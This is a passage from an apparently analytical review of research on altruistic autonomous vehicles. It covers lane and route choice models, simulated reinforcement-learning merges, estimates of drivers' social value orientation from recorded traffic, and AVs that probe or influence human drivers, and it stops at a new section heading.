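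According to the main theorem, AVs do not change total delay at all until their share exceeds the share of drivers who would stay in all-human traffic. Delay then falls until the AV share reaches the optimal steadfast share, and after that it stays at its minimum. In the paper's numerical example these points are at about 60 and 70 per cent. The percentages refer to vehicles going straight on in the outer lane, not to all traffic. For 100 such vehicles, the theorem implies the following:

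| AVs | AVs that stay | AVs that bypass | Humans who stay | Humans who bypass | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | unchanged |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 | unchanged |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | unchanged |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | lowest |
| 80 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | lowest |

With up to 60 AVs, each AV that stays in its lane replaces one human who would otherwise have stayed. The two lanes remain equally slow, so the AVs' altruism doesn't delay their riders or help anyone. With 60 to 70 AVs, the AVs' lane is slower than the humans' lane. It is also slower than it was before there were any AVs, so AV riders lose time in absolute terms, unlike those in the two-road example.

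To apply the theorem, a controller needs the traffic flows and the cost of each manoeuvre at that ramp. It does not need any driver's SVO, because the model treats all humans as selfish. The researchers fitted the costs to 415 runs of a traffic simulator. In further runs, the model's lane-choice predictions were off by 1 to 1.6 per cent on average, and by up to 11 per cent when speed limits changed. The drivers in those runs were also simulated, so this accuracy does not show that real people choose lanes selfishly.

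### Human drivers with different preferences

The paper then gives each type of driver an SVO angle, which sets how much marginal social cost counts against the driver's own delay. Each type has a switching point, the steadfast share at which it is indifferent between the lanes. The type stays when the share is below that point and bypasses when it is above. The theorem for mixed preferences shows that at most one type can be split between the lanes at any time. While a type is split, the total steadfast share stays at that type's switching point, so adding AVs doesn't change total delay. Total delay therefore falls in stages, with a flat stretch for each type that splits. Between these stretches, the paper's equations make delay change gradually, as it does between 60 and 70 AVs in the table, although the paper describes the drops as abrupt.

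In a numerical comparison with lighter traffic, the improvement occurred as the share of AVs rose from about 65 to 70 per cent with one type of AV and one type of human, and from about 75 to 80 per cent with several types of each. The comparison varied both the AVs and the humans at the same time, so it does not show how much human preferences contributed to the improvement coming at a higher AV share. AVs that were only partly altruistic also left total delay above the optimum, even when they were very common.

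AVs can reduce delay less if human drivers are considerate, because those drivers already prevent some of it. In the paper's formulas, a selfish driver's switching point is the all-human share (60 per cent in the table), and a fully altruistic driver's is the optimum (70 per cent). If every human had the Dutch panel's average angle of 28.4 degrees, about 65 per cent would stay. That would remove roughly three quarters of the avoidable delay before any AVs arrived, assuming that people know how much delay their lane choice causes others and act on it. AVs would then have no effect until they made up 65 per cent of these vehicles, and the remaining gain would be small.

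Predicting where the flat stretches lie therefore requires knowing the share of human drivers with each SVO. This is much easier to learn than a particular driver's SVO, because a survey can roughly estimate it.

### Networks on which altruism raises total delay

*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* examines when AVs help on a given network. It assumes that all humans are selfish, that all AVs are fully altruistic, and that travel time on a road depends only on the total number of vehicles there. For a standard family of travel-time formulas, the paper proves that total delay at equilibrium has a single value, so one can compare traffic with and without AVs.

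Total delay cannot rise if no route carries more human drivers than it did before the AVs came. This condition always holds when everyone passes through the same sequence of junctions and chooses only between parallel roads from one junction to the next. With linear travel times, altruistic AVs have no effect if all routes take equally long when empty. A selfish driver compares routes by empty-road time plus congestion delay, while an altruistic AV counts the congestion delay twice. If the empty-road times are equal, both rank the routes in the same order.

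The paper's numerical example has five routes, including one that uses a connecting road to cross between two others. Total delay falls overall as the share of AVs rises, though it again stays flat over some ranges. The travel times given in the paper imply a fall of about 6 per cent when every vehicle is an AV. When the researchers made the direct road much slower, adding AVs increased total delay until they made up about 5 per cent of traffic.

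This happens because each AV calculates marginal social cost as if everyone else will stay on their current route. The paper gives no unit of time, so this example uses minutes. When all drivers are human, each trip takes 13.9 minutes, while the direct road takes 18.3. An AV on the direct road adds 18.3 minutes to total delay, compared with 18.8 on the best alternative, so moving there appears to save half a minute. But human drivers then change routes, and more of them use the connecting road, where they add more to everyone's delay. Each of the first AVs to move loses 4.41 minutes and saves the other drivers a combined 4.38. The paper's condition for harm is essentially that the AV's loss exceeds what others gain after the humans have changed routes. In this example, total delay rises by only about 0.1 per cent.

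Altruistic AVs can do much more harm when they cannot use every road. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, gives an example with three roads, slightly altered here. Road A takes 1.9 hours, road B takes 2x hours, where x is the share of all vehicles using it, and road C takes 1 hour. Half the vehicles are AVs, which cannot use road C. If the AVs are selfish, they take B and the humans take C, and every trip lasts 1 hour. Altruistic AVs take A instead, because the marginal social cost of B is 4x, or 2 hours, which exceeds A's 1.9. Humans then move from C to B until B again takes 1 hour. Their trips still last 1 hour, but the AVs' trips last 1.9, so the average rises to 1.45 hours.

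In Brown's original example, road A takes 2 hours and the average trip takes 1.5 hours, the worst possible result on networks of this kind with linear travel times. Selfishness alone can raise total delay to at most 4/3 of the optimum. An even split between altruistic and selfish traffic is the worst case, and with 10 per cent altruists, total delay can be at most 1.1 times the selfish delay. These limits are higher when congestion builds up more steeply. In the formula traffic planners commonly use, travel time rises with the fourth power of traffic, and an even split could triple total delay. Brown also uses an earlier result that selfish drivers as a group never lose from this change, so the altruists bear all the harm.

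These are worst cases on networks chosen to produce them. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, identify conditions under which adding altruists never raises total delay. The network must consist of roads joined end to end or side by side, all vehicles must be able to use the same routes, and every route on the map must be open. A single banned turn can break the last condition, and in one of their examples it allows total delay to rise from 4 to 5 when half the traffic becomes altruistic. Real cities have many banned turns, and an AV approved only for certain roads would break the condition that all vehicles can use the same routes.

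*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* cites a 2020 proof by Philip Brown and Jason Marden that if a rule ignores the network's layout and reduces delay on some networks, it must increase delay on others. The paper also shows that putting the whole AV fleet under one controller leads to the same equilibrium if the controller takes the humans' routes as fixed. A controller that anticipates the humans' response, like the one at the weaving ramp, can do better. It never has to make traffic worse, because it can always send its AVs where selfish cars would have gone. To do better, it must predict how human drivers as a group will change routes, and traffic counts can help reveal this without any driver signalling an SVO.

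## Simulated highway merges with trained altruistic cars

Models of route choice can treat human drivers as a flow, but an AV at a merge has only a few seconds to respond to the individual drivers around it. In three 2021 studies, Toghi and colleagues tested in a simulator whether AVs could learn to do this from experience. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. The AVs start with no driving skill and learn everything from the same reward, including how to avoid collisions and make room for a car on the ramp.

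### How the AVs learn

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, an AV receives a table of numbers with one row for itself, one for the merging vehicle and one for each of the nearest other vehicles. Each row gives a vehicle's position, speed, heading and recent manoeuvres, and whether it is an AV. V2V lets the table include vehicles that the AV cannot see. In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, the AV instead receives ten successive pictures of the road, in which a vehicle's brightness depends on its relative speed. Both formats mark the merging vehicle, so the AV does not have to work out which vehicle is trying to merge. In one test, adding the merging vehicle's row to the table cut failed merges from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent.

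The AV then chooses one of five actions: move one lane left, move one lane right, accelerate, decelerate or carry on as before. A conventional controller turns the choice into steering and throttle. In the study that uses pictures, the AV chooses once a second.

After each action the AV receives a reward. Equation 13 of *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* splits it into three parts, which in words are

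total reward = own reward × cos(φ)

+ (other AVs' rewards + merge bonus) × sin(θ) sin(φ)

+ (HVs' rewards + merge bonus) × cos(θ) sin(φ)

φ is the SVO angle, and θ sets the balance between cooperation among AVs and sympathy for HVs. The AV's own reward rises with speed and distance travelled and falls with changes in acceleration. An HV's reward is roughly its speed. The AV also receives a merge bonus of 0.5 when the merging vehicle gets onto the main road. This bonus belongs to the second line if the merging vehicle is an AV and to the third if it is an HV.

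The researchers compared three kinds of AV. The table shows the weights for each, with φ = 45 degrees as an example for the two altruistic kinds.

| AV | Own reward | Other AVs' rewards | HVs' rewards | Bonus when an AV merges | Bonus when a human merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (φ = 0°) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperative-only (θ = 90°) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Sympathetic and cooperative (θ = 45°) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

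A neural network in the AV estimates the long-run reward of each of the five actions. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5 per cent, so a bonus ten steps away keeps about 60 per cent of its value. Because the estimates include later rewards, an AV can learn that braking now can be worth the loss of speed if a merge follows. After each action, the network compares its estimate with the reward received and its estimate for the new situation, then adjusts. Most of an episode is uneventful cruising, so the researchers trained the network more often on moments near the merging point.

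When several AVs train at once, each learns to respond to others that are also changing, so what it has learned may soon be out of date. Toghi and colleagues therefore let one AV update its network while the other three kept theirs fixed. That AV then passed its new network to the others before the next took its turn, so all four drive by the same policy. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning* keeps this rotation but uses a different algorithm, in which one network chooses the action and another estimates how promising the situation is.

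### What the trained AVs did

The main experiments in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* simulated 4 autonomous and 20 human-driven vehicles in episodes lasting 18 seconds. The merging vehicle approached at about 24 metres per second, or 86 km/h. After training, the researchers ran 2,000 new episodes with more varied starting positions. The companion study used 3,000 test episodes, with starting positions spread over a range four times as wide as in training.

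When the merging driver was human, most merges failed if the AVs were selfish or cooperative-only, and most succeeded if the AVs were sympathetic. Among selfish AVs, an autonomous merging vehicle did better than a human driver because it took more risks and tried more ways to merge, but it still failed in more than a third of episodes in one study and more than half in the other. Cooperative-only AVs let an autonomous vehicle merge almost every time, and adding sympathy made those merges only slightly safer. Toghi and colleagues did not test AVs with sympathy alone because they thought they could infer the result from the other settings. That inference is doubtful, since the effects of sympathy and cooperation may not simply add when several AVs have to act together.

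The altruistic AVs took different roles. In one episode, a "guide" AV slowed down and moved left to leave space for the ramp car, then moved back to the right when an HV blocked its new lane. The other AVs sped up. Strongly and weakly sympathetic guide AVs both let the ramp car merge, but the strongly sympathetic one slowed and kept blocking the vehicles behind it until the ramp car was safely in, while the weakly sympathetic one braked briefly and then overtook the ramp car.

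The researchers also trained many sets of AVs at different SVO angles and got the best results at an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. This fits the invented example in the first section, where the purely altruistic AV brakes harder than is useful. Toghi and colleagues had another reason to expect this result. Too much altruism can stop an AV from learning the basics of driving, presumably because its own reward then has little influence on what it learns. The experiments did not test these explanations separately. The best angle also depends on the size of the bonus, the number of vehicles nearby and the scale of each reward, so it is specific to this simulator and does not establish how altruistic a real AV should be.

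Merges failed in 74.4 per cent of episodes when only the guide AV was altruistic, and in 12.2 per cent when all four AVs were. Toghi and colleagues had designed the scene so that no AV could make the merge possible alone, so the result is better evidence that the design worked than evidence about ordinary ramps, where a merging car often needs only one driver to slow down.

If some real merges do need several altruistic AVs, they will rarely benefit until AVs are common. Four AVs among 24 vehicles is about 17 per cent. If AVs made up 5 per cent of traffic and were spread at random, only about 3 per cent of groups of 24 vehicles would contain four or more. Those AVs would also have to work together as well as four copies of one policy do.

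Toghi and colleagues found that both AVs and HVs travelled farther on average with sympathetic AVs than with selfish ones, even though the guide AV slows down everyone behind it to help one car. They explain that the delay fades as it passes back through the line because the gaps between vehicles can shrink and grow. The average does not show whether the drivers directly behind the guide AV also gained.

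These results also depend on the network. In the companion study, Toghi and colleagues varied the starting positions more widely, and the crash rate of the network from *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* rose from 6.2 to 78.9 per cent. The crash rate of the network that learned from pictures rose from 3.3 to 4.8 per cent. An altruistic objective is therefore of little use if the AV cannot also drive well in situations that differ from its training.

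### The merge bonus and the barrier

Toghi and colleagues report that the merge bonus has roughly ten times the effect of the other parts of the reward. It dominates the training, so the AVs learn mainly to get one particular car onto the main road. This complicates the comparison between types of AV, because under equation 13 only sympathetic AVs receive the bonus when a human merges. Selfish and cooperative-only AVs gain nothing from that merge and rarely help with it. When an AV merges, cooperative-only AVs also receive the bonus, and they help almost every time.

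None of the three studies tests a selfish AV that also receives the merge bonus, which would show how much of the improvement comes from caring about other people's travel and how much from rewarding the merge directly. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning* provides some evidence, because its reward formula adds up the other vehicles' driving performance and has no separate bonus. AVs at 45 degrees still had fewer crashes and better traffic flow than AVs at 0 degrees. The merge probably still had a large effect on the reward, since merging lets the ramp car travel farther and distance counts towards its performance.

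The bonus is also specific to the task. An AV trained this way learns what counts as help from a marker the researchers defined by hand, and it would need another to help a driver leave the motorway. Toghi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future AVs could learn the marker from data.

In the simulator, no vehicle can stop on the motorway or the ramp, so a car that fails to merge hits a barrier at the end. The researchers set this rule to exclude solutions in which vehicles simply stop on a motorway. But a real driver who misses every gap can usually brake, and may lose only half a minute, so the simulated crash rates are not forecasts for real ramps.

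This rule also means that the three measures of success largely repeat one another. With one altruistic AV, 74.5 per cent of episodes had a crash and 74.4 per cent a failed merge. With four, the figures were 12.8 and 12.2 per cent. Average distance rose from 268.5 to 334.4 metres, but this could have happened without any improvement in traffic flow if episodes with a successful merge had an average distance about 106 metres longer than the others. When Toghi and colleagues looked for the best SVO, they gave equal weight to crashes and failed merges, which in these episodes nearly counted the same event twice. The measures differ more in other tests. In the test where only 1.7 per cent of merges failed, 8.3 per cent of episodes still had a crash, so most of those crashes had a cause other than a failed merge.

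### What the simulated humans can do

Toghi and colleagues describe their AVs as trained "with no assumption on humans' behavior". This is correct in the narrow sense that the AVs start without a model of human drivers and must learn from experience how those drivers respond. But all of that experience comes from simulated drivers, whose behaviour the researchers had to specify.

The *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM) sets how fast a simulated human drives:

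acceleration = maximum acceleration × [1 − (speed / desired speed)⁴ − (desired gap / actual gap)²]

The simulated driver speeds up on an open road and brakes when the gap ahead gets too small. The desired gap grows with speed and with how quickly the driver closes in on the car in front. With the 2021 settings, a driver travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres behind an AV at the same speed, accelerates very slightly. If the AV drops to 18 metres per second, the driver brakes at about 1.7 metres per second squared. A guide AV can therefore slow a whole line of simulated humans by slowing down itself. Most real drivers would brake too, but some would tailgate, sound the horn or pull out in anger.

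The second model, known as MOBIL, decides when a simulated human changes lane. First, the change must not force the car behind in the new lane to brake too hard. Then the driver adds up

own gain in acceleration + politeness × gain of the cars behind in both lanes

and changes lane if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the driver would gain 0.5, the cars behind would together lose 0.8, and the threshold is 0.2. A driver with no politeness changes lane. One with a politeness of 0.5 gets a total of 0.1 and stays. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, politeness comes from an SVO that the researchers drew from data on real people, so the simulated humans do differ in how considerate they are.

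Neither formula, however, has a term for the car on the ramp. A simulated human with a very high SVO will not slow down for a car still waiting to merge, because SVO affects only lane changes, where it applies only to the cars behind. Toghi and colleagues observe that their AVs learned not to rely on humans, since humans commonly act selfishly and do not slow down for the merging vehicle. But the models gave simulated drivers no way to help that vehicle, so the simulations cannot show whether real drivers would.

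The researchers also hypothesised that the AVs implicitly learn human drivers' SVO and use it to guide those drivers. Their evidence is the single episode with the guide AV. It shows that the AV can deal with the drivers around it, but not that it distinguishes considerate drivers from selfish ones, because a policy suited to the average simulated driver might produce the same manoeuvres.

The researchers call their human model conservative and worry that this may exaggerate how often humans fail to merge, so they repeated the tests with an autonomous merging vehicle. But the simulated humans were set to keep aggressively short gaps of half a second plus one metre, or 13.5 metres at 25 metres per second. In 2022 the same group used those values for drivers it classed as aggressive. Such short gaps make it harder to merge without help, which increases the value of AVs that make room.

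The selfish drivers in *Altruistic Maneuver Planning* serve as a worst case, but an AV could meet worse. Because they follow IDM and MOBIL, they brake predictably, treat AVs like any other car and remember nothing between encounters. They may take a gap that an AV has opened for the ramp car if the lane change benefits them, but they can't learn that AVs open gaps and start looking for them, as real people may. Toghi and colleagues argue in the same study that driver models built without AVs may not hold when people meet AVs, and this objection applies to IDM and MOBIL.

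The AVs' measure of welfare also counts only the speed lost by a driver stuck behind a guide AV, not the frustration or fear a real person might feel.

### Varying the human drivers

Toghi and colleagues left other kinds of human behaviour to future work, and Valiente and colleagues took this up in 2022. They gave the simulated humans three driving styles, added motorway exits to the merges, and used 4 AVs and 18 HVs. They also added a safety filter that predicts how close an AV's chosen action would bring it to a collision over the next few steps, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The AV then takes the best remaining action according to its altruistic policy, because choosing the safest one could make it drive too cautiously.

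The table gives some settings for each style, the gap such a driver wants at a steady 30 metres per second, and the crash rates Valiente and colleagues report.

| | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness in lane changes | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Desired gap at 30 m/s | 16 m | 32 m | 96 m |
| Episodes with a crash, one altruistic AV | 24.1% | 17.4% | 2.3% |
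| Episodes with a crash, all AVs altruistic | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |

Altruistic AVs improved on selfish ones most when the human drivers were aggressive. Conservative drivers leave so much space that the ramp car can usually merge anyway, and even with a single altruistic AV only 2.3 per cent of episodes ended in a crash. Among aggressive drivers, the guide AV held back the cars behind it. Among moderate drivers it slowed briefly and then accelerated away, and among conservative drivers the AVs sped up without sacrificing anything. The selfish AVs in this comparison also had the safety filter, so the filter alone does not explain the advantage of altruism. The filter probably helps explain why the new system crashed in only 0.2 per cent of episodes among aggressive drivers, compared with 3.1 per cent for the group's best network in 2021.

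Valiente and colleagues next trained AVs among drivers of one style and tested them among drivers of another. The AVs that did worst had trained among conservative drivers and were tested among aggressive ones. The researchers believe that these AVs had learned to rely on humans to make room. If so, an AV can learn to depend on human cooperation without being programmed to, and its altruistic objective does not protect it when humans don't cooperate. AVs that had trained among moderate drivers, or a mixture of all three styles, did much better.

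This is the clearest evidence against the claim that such AVs make no assumptions about humans. They learn assumptions from the drivers they train with. Training with a mixture of drivers broadens those assumptions but does not remove them, and the mixture in this study consisted of the same three driving styles used in the tests.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of selfishness and aggressiveness. Valiente and colleagues distinguish the two, but their aggressive drivers have no politeness and their conservative ones have the most, so no simulated driver is both selfish and cautious, or both considerate and aggressive. The benefit of altruistic AVs may therefore depend on how closely people follow the car ahead and have little to do with how much they care about others. The researchers emphasise that humans change their behaviour in response to other vehicles, yet their simulated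 drivers react by fixed rules. They acknowledge that the driver models do not come from recorded human driving.

### Later studies

Later learning-based work has mostly moved to other questions. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) trains AVs to choose routes through city networks and adds to their reward the same marginal social cost that the route models in the previous section use. In a simulation of the German city of Ingolstadt, making 40 per cent of vehicles selfish AVs increased everyone else's travel times by 1.7 per cent. The social reward cut this increase by about a third, to 1.1 per cent, so other drivers were still slightly worse off than without the AVs. The benefit appeared in every city tested. But when the researchers gave the social cost more weight, the system no longer reached the performance they wanted,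 much as the merging AVs did worse at very high SVO angles.

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) also studies route choice. It adds AVs with different behavioural strategies to a network of selfish human drivers and shows that the choice of strategy can change traffic flow. Neither study has an AV make room for a particular person, so they offer only indirect support for the merging results.

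Later research on merging has partly taken up an approach that the 2021 studies rejected. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), an AV estimates other drivers' style from their immediate reactions to it during the merge and adjusts its own payoffs accordingly. The method treats human drivers as *boundedly rational*, meaning that they do not always find their best move. The AV is the one merging, so the study does not test altruism toward a human on a ramp, but it does challenge the view of Valiente and colleagues that such encounters are too short for an AV to learn anything useful about the driver.

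The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that traffic can become safer and smoother when vehicles have suitable social preferences between altruistic and selfish. This agrees with the 2021 results but does not show whether the benefit would last if the humans could learn too.

None of these later studies tests altruistic AVs at a merge against drivers who learn to exploit them, so it is still unknown whether the benefit found in 2021 and 2022 would last. Researchers could test this by adapting the rotation that Toghi and colleagues used for training. They could keep the altruistic AVs fixed while simulated humans learn to maximise their own speed, then keep the humans fixed while the AVs learn again, and repeat. If the humans learned to race for every gap that an AV opened, the ramp car might be no better off than with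 selfish AVs. The guide AV is especially vulnerable because it works by slowing people down, and participants in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* soon learned to get past a car that tried to do that.

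## Recorded driving: estimating a driver's selfishness from motion

An AV could also try to estimate how considerate the driver beside it is. Drivers can't state their SVO, but selfish and considerate drivers tend to move differently when someone wants to merge, and an AV's sensors can detect the difference. The AV could then go ahead of drivers who would let it in and wait for those who would not. This is the main alternative to the approach of Toghi and colleagues, whose AVs make room for other drivers without estimating how considerate they are.

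How useful an estimate is depends on where the AV is. On the main road, an AV that is altruistic enough yields no matter what the ramp driver is likely to do, as in the first Chicken game, so an estimate would not change its choice. An AV on the ramp, or one turning left across oncoming traffic, needs another driver to yield, so however altruistic it is, it still has to judge whether the next driver will slow down.

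### From a car's path to an angle

*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) treats driving as a game in which each driver chooses a path over a short stretch of time. A path earns a reward for things like progress, comfort and distance from other cars, and each driver maximises the SVO-weighted total from the first section. An oncoming driver at 0 degrees therefore never brakes to let an AV turn left, while one at 45 degrees brakes if the AV gains more than the driver loses.

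The researchers learned the rewards from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101, made in 2005 for a US government project called NGSIM. They used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. The method assumes that people usually choose the better path. The probability of a path is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility, so a path with one more unit of utility is about 2.7 times as likely. The learned reward is the one that makes the recorded paths most probable.

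Each driver's best path also depends on what the other does. If the AV edges over, the other driver may brake, which makes edging over more attractive. Schwarting and colleagues therefore look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no driver would do better by changing only their own. Updating each driver's plan in turn in response to the others could take too long on the road, so they combine all the drivers' planning problems into one that standard software can solve.

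To estimate an SVO, the AV calculates the path the other driver would take at each of several angles, and rates an angle as more likely the more closely its path matches what the driver actually does. In an invented example, the model predicts that a driver at 0 degrees will cover 50 metres in two seconds and one at 45 degrees will cover 46, and the driver actually covers 47. Suppose the likelihood follows a bell curve around each prediction. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the observed distance is about 55 times as likely at 45 degrees as at 0. If the standard deviation is 2 metres, it is only 2.7 times as likely. The AV's confidence therefore depends heavily on how far its designers expect real drivers to stray from the model.

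The AV then chooses its own SVO, computes the equilibrium using its estimates of the other drivers' SVOs, carries out the start of its plan and repeats the process. In a simulated left turn, it waited for two selfish cars to pass, then turned when a third, altruistic car slowed down. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial SVO may be desirable for the AV itself, although they also mention making it more competitive when merging. An AV can therefore estimate other drivers' preferences and still be altruistic.

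### How much the estimate improves predictions

Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on 92 merges from the recordings. The table gives the average squared error in predicted position, relative to the simplest model.

| Model of the drivers | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes | 1.00 |
| A game between selfish drivers | 0.95 |
| A game with the best fixed SVO for each encounter | 0.82 |
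| A game with an SVO that the model keeps updating | 0.75 |

The reported improvement of 25 per cent compares the last row with the first. About 5 percentage points of it come from treating the merge as a game, before SVO is added. The measure squares each error, so a 25 per cent reduction means that the typical error in metres falls by about 13 per cent.

An SVO estimate that changes over time also predicts better than the best fixed one, which is odd if SVO is a lasting trait. In one recorded merge, a driver on the main road left no room and was rated selfish after two seconds. By five seconds the driver had dropped back, and the estimate had become more prosocial. Once the other car was in, the driver closed the gap and the estimate returned to selfish. This person's preferences probably did not change twice in a few seconds, since scores in the Dutch panel were stable over months. The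 estimate seems to describe what the driver is doing at that moment. This can still help with prediction, but much of the information comes only when the driver yields, and any AV could see the gap opening then.

The researchers also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others (P < 0.002). The fact that their lane was ending explains this more simply than a willingness to accept a loss to put someone else further behind, which is what "competitive" literally means. The same driver might look considerate a minute later on the main road, with nothing at stake. The finding is still useful for an AV on the main road because it suggests that the ramp driver is less likely than others to give way. This is a modest argument for letting the ramp driver in without waiting for an estimate of their selfishness.

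### What else could explain the braking

Suppose an AV needs to merge where two lanes of a city street become one. It starts with even odds that the driver beside it is considerate or selfish. In this situation a considerate driver brakes 60 per cent of the time and a selfish one 15 per cent. The driver brakes, so by Bayes' rule the probability that this driver is considerate becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.8

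Suppose there is a red light ahead, for which both kinds of driver brake 95 per cent of the time. The AV then learns nothing from the braking, and the probability stays at 0.5. If the AV cannot see the light and assumes an even chance that it is red, the probability rises only to about 0.58. Further braking would not help much, because the same red light would explain all of it.

Even a 0.8 chance that the driver is considerate gives the AV little to act on. If considerate drivers yield 90 per cent of the time and selfish ones 10 per cent, the chance that this driver will yield is 0.74. In the Chicken game with a severe crash, a selfish AV should go only if that chance is above 0.97. Certainty that the driver was considerate would raise the chance only to 0.9, which is still too low. The threshold is lower for a real AV while it has room to pull back, because it can begin to move over and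 then retreat if the driver doesn't yield. But the AV needs to predict the driver's next action, and SVO is only one influence on that.

Attention and risk tolerance also affect how a person drives. A driver who holds speed may be selfish, may be reading a message, may think a small gap is safe, or may be unable to see the AV behind a lorry. A driver who drops back may be making room or may have stopped concentrating. The AV should respond differently in each case, because a selfish driver who has seen it will normally brake to avoid hitting it, while a considerate driver who hasn't seen it will not.

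*SocialDriveGen* (2025), which generates varied traffic for simulations, makes a related objection to Schwarting and colleagues' single angle. One angle cannot distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone, including themselves, from a selfish driver, who cares a lot about themselves. Between 0 and 90 degrees, the formula's sine and cosine are never both small, so every driver in the model cares a great deal about somebody. *SocialDriveGen* treats concern for oneself and concern for others as separate quantities. It also argues that drivers can realistically care only about each other's safety and comfort, because they cannot see where the other person is trying to go.

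*SocialTraj* (2025) still represents SVO as a single angle. It updates its estimate of a driver's SVO from past motion, gives more weight to the most informative moments, and uses the result to predict several possible paths. Its example is a recorded merge on another NGSIM road, Interstate 80. A car travelling at about 16 metres per second begins to move into a lane behind a car travelling at about 7. The SVO estimates for both drivers start near 0 degrees. After about a second, the faster driver brakes hard, which *SocialTraj* interprets as a partial shift towards cooperation. This is weak evidence of a change in SVO, because a driver moving in behind a car travelling at less than half their speed has to brake whether they are considerate or not.

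Both this case and the 92 merges come from recordings, in which the drivers never met the AV. Recordings can be used to test whether the AV would have predicted those drivers correctly, but not whether its actions would have changed their behavior or whether its plan would have worked. A test on real vehicles would have to measure all three. It would also need to compare the AV with one that used the same sensors and predictions but no SVO, because otherwise a successful merge could not be credited to the SVO estimate.

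The estimate may also come too late. In a simulated merge, Schwarting and colleagues gave the driver beside the AV an SVO of 80 degrees. The AV's estimate was inaccurate and uncertain until the AV neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to affect each other. The estimate then quickly settled on the right value, but it drifted away again after the merge, since selfish and altruistic drivers drive much alike when they aren't interacting with other cars.

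Suppose the two cars begin to affect each other 100 metres before the lane ends and the AV is travelling at 24 metres per second, as in the simulations of Toghi and colleagues. Stopping with firm braking of 4 metres per second squared takes 72 metres, which leaves 28 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to learn about the driver before the AV must brake or commit to the merge. Valiente and colleagues' phrase "almost impossible" is too strong if it covers cases like this simulated merge, in which the estimate did settle. But the simulated driver had a true SVO to estimate, and a real driver may not follow the formula at all.

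### Testing the driver

An AV can get more information by doing something that forces the driver to react. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had an AV test whether a driver was attentive by nudging towards the driver's lane, braking slightly in front of the driver or inching into a junction. The AV chose the actions predicted to reduce its uncertainty most, usually ones that attentive and distracted drivers would respond to very differently. Its objective also included avoiding a collision.

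Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The AV identified whether they were attentive more accurately when it tested them than when it only watched. In simulations with idealised drivers, watching alone sometimes led it to mistake distracted drivers for attentive ones, or the reverse. With the real participants, the AV's estimates were still far from certain. Across both methods, it gave attentive drivers an average probability of 0.66 of being attentive, compared with 0.34 for distracted ones. Attention should also be easier to study than SVO, because researchers can control whether a driver is distracted but not how selfish the driver is.

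The AV used what it learned. When drivers were distracted, it returned to its own lane instead of completing the nudge, braked less in front of them, and backed up at the junction to make room.

This kind of test burdens considerate drivers, who have to brake for a car that may only be checking whether they would. An altruistic AV should count that as a loss. Sadigh and colleagues did not study whether people would accept such tests. They assumed that a driver's state stays the same during the encounter, but acknowledged that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive, so the AV could cause some of the selfishness it measures.

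### Counting on the driver to yield

An AV can plan around a driver's reactions as well as learn from them. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that the traditional method, in which an AV predicts everyone's path and stays out of the way, makes the AV defensive and hard to understand. Their AV predicts how a driver would respond to each of its possible actions, then chooses the action that best serves its own objective. The same method led the AV to merge in front of drivers to make them slow down, block two lanes to send someone into a third and, more courteously, back up slightly at a junction so that the other car would go first.

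Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game, in which the AV acts first and the human chooses the best response. Schwarting and colleagues avoided this assumption because it is unclear who leads on many roads. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows that the assumption can change where an AV merges during a lane change. An AV that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind, while one that expects the human to brake merges ahead.

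The model also assumes that the human driver knows the AV's plan for the next few moments and responds in their own best interest. A driver looking at a phone does neither. Suppose an AV travelling at 20 metres per second moves in 12 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 25. If the driver reacts after one second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 11.25 metres and the cars just miss. If the driver takes two seconds to react, they hit the AV at a relative speed of about 4 metres per second. The AV can escape by speeding up, but only if it notices quickly enough that its prediction was wrong. AVs have crashed on public roads after expecting another vehicle to yield.

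### Expecting nobody to yield

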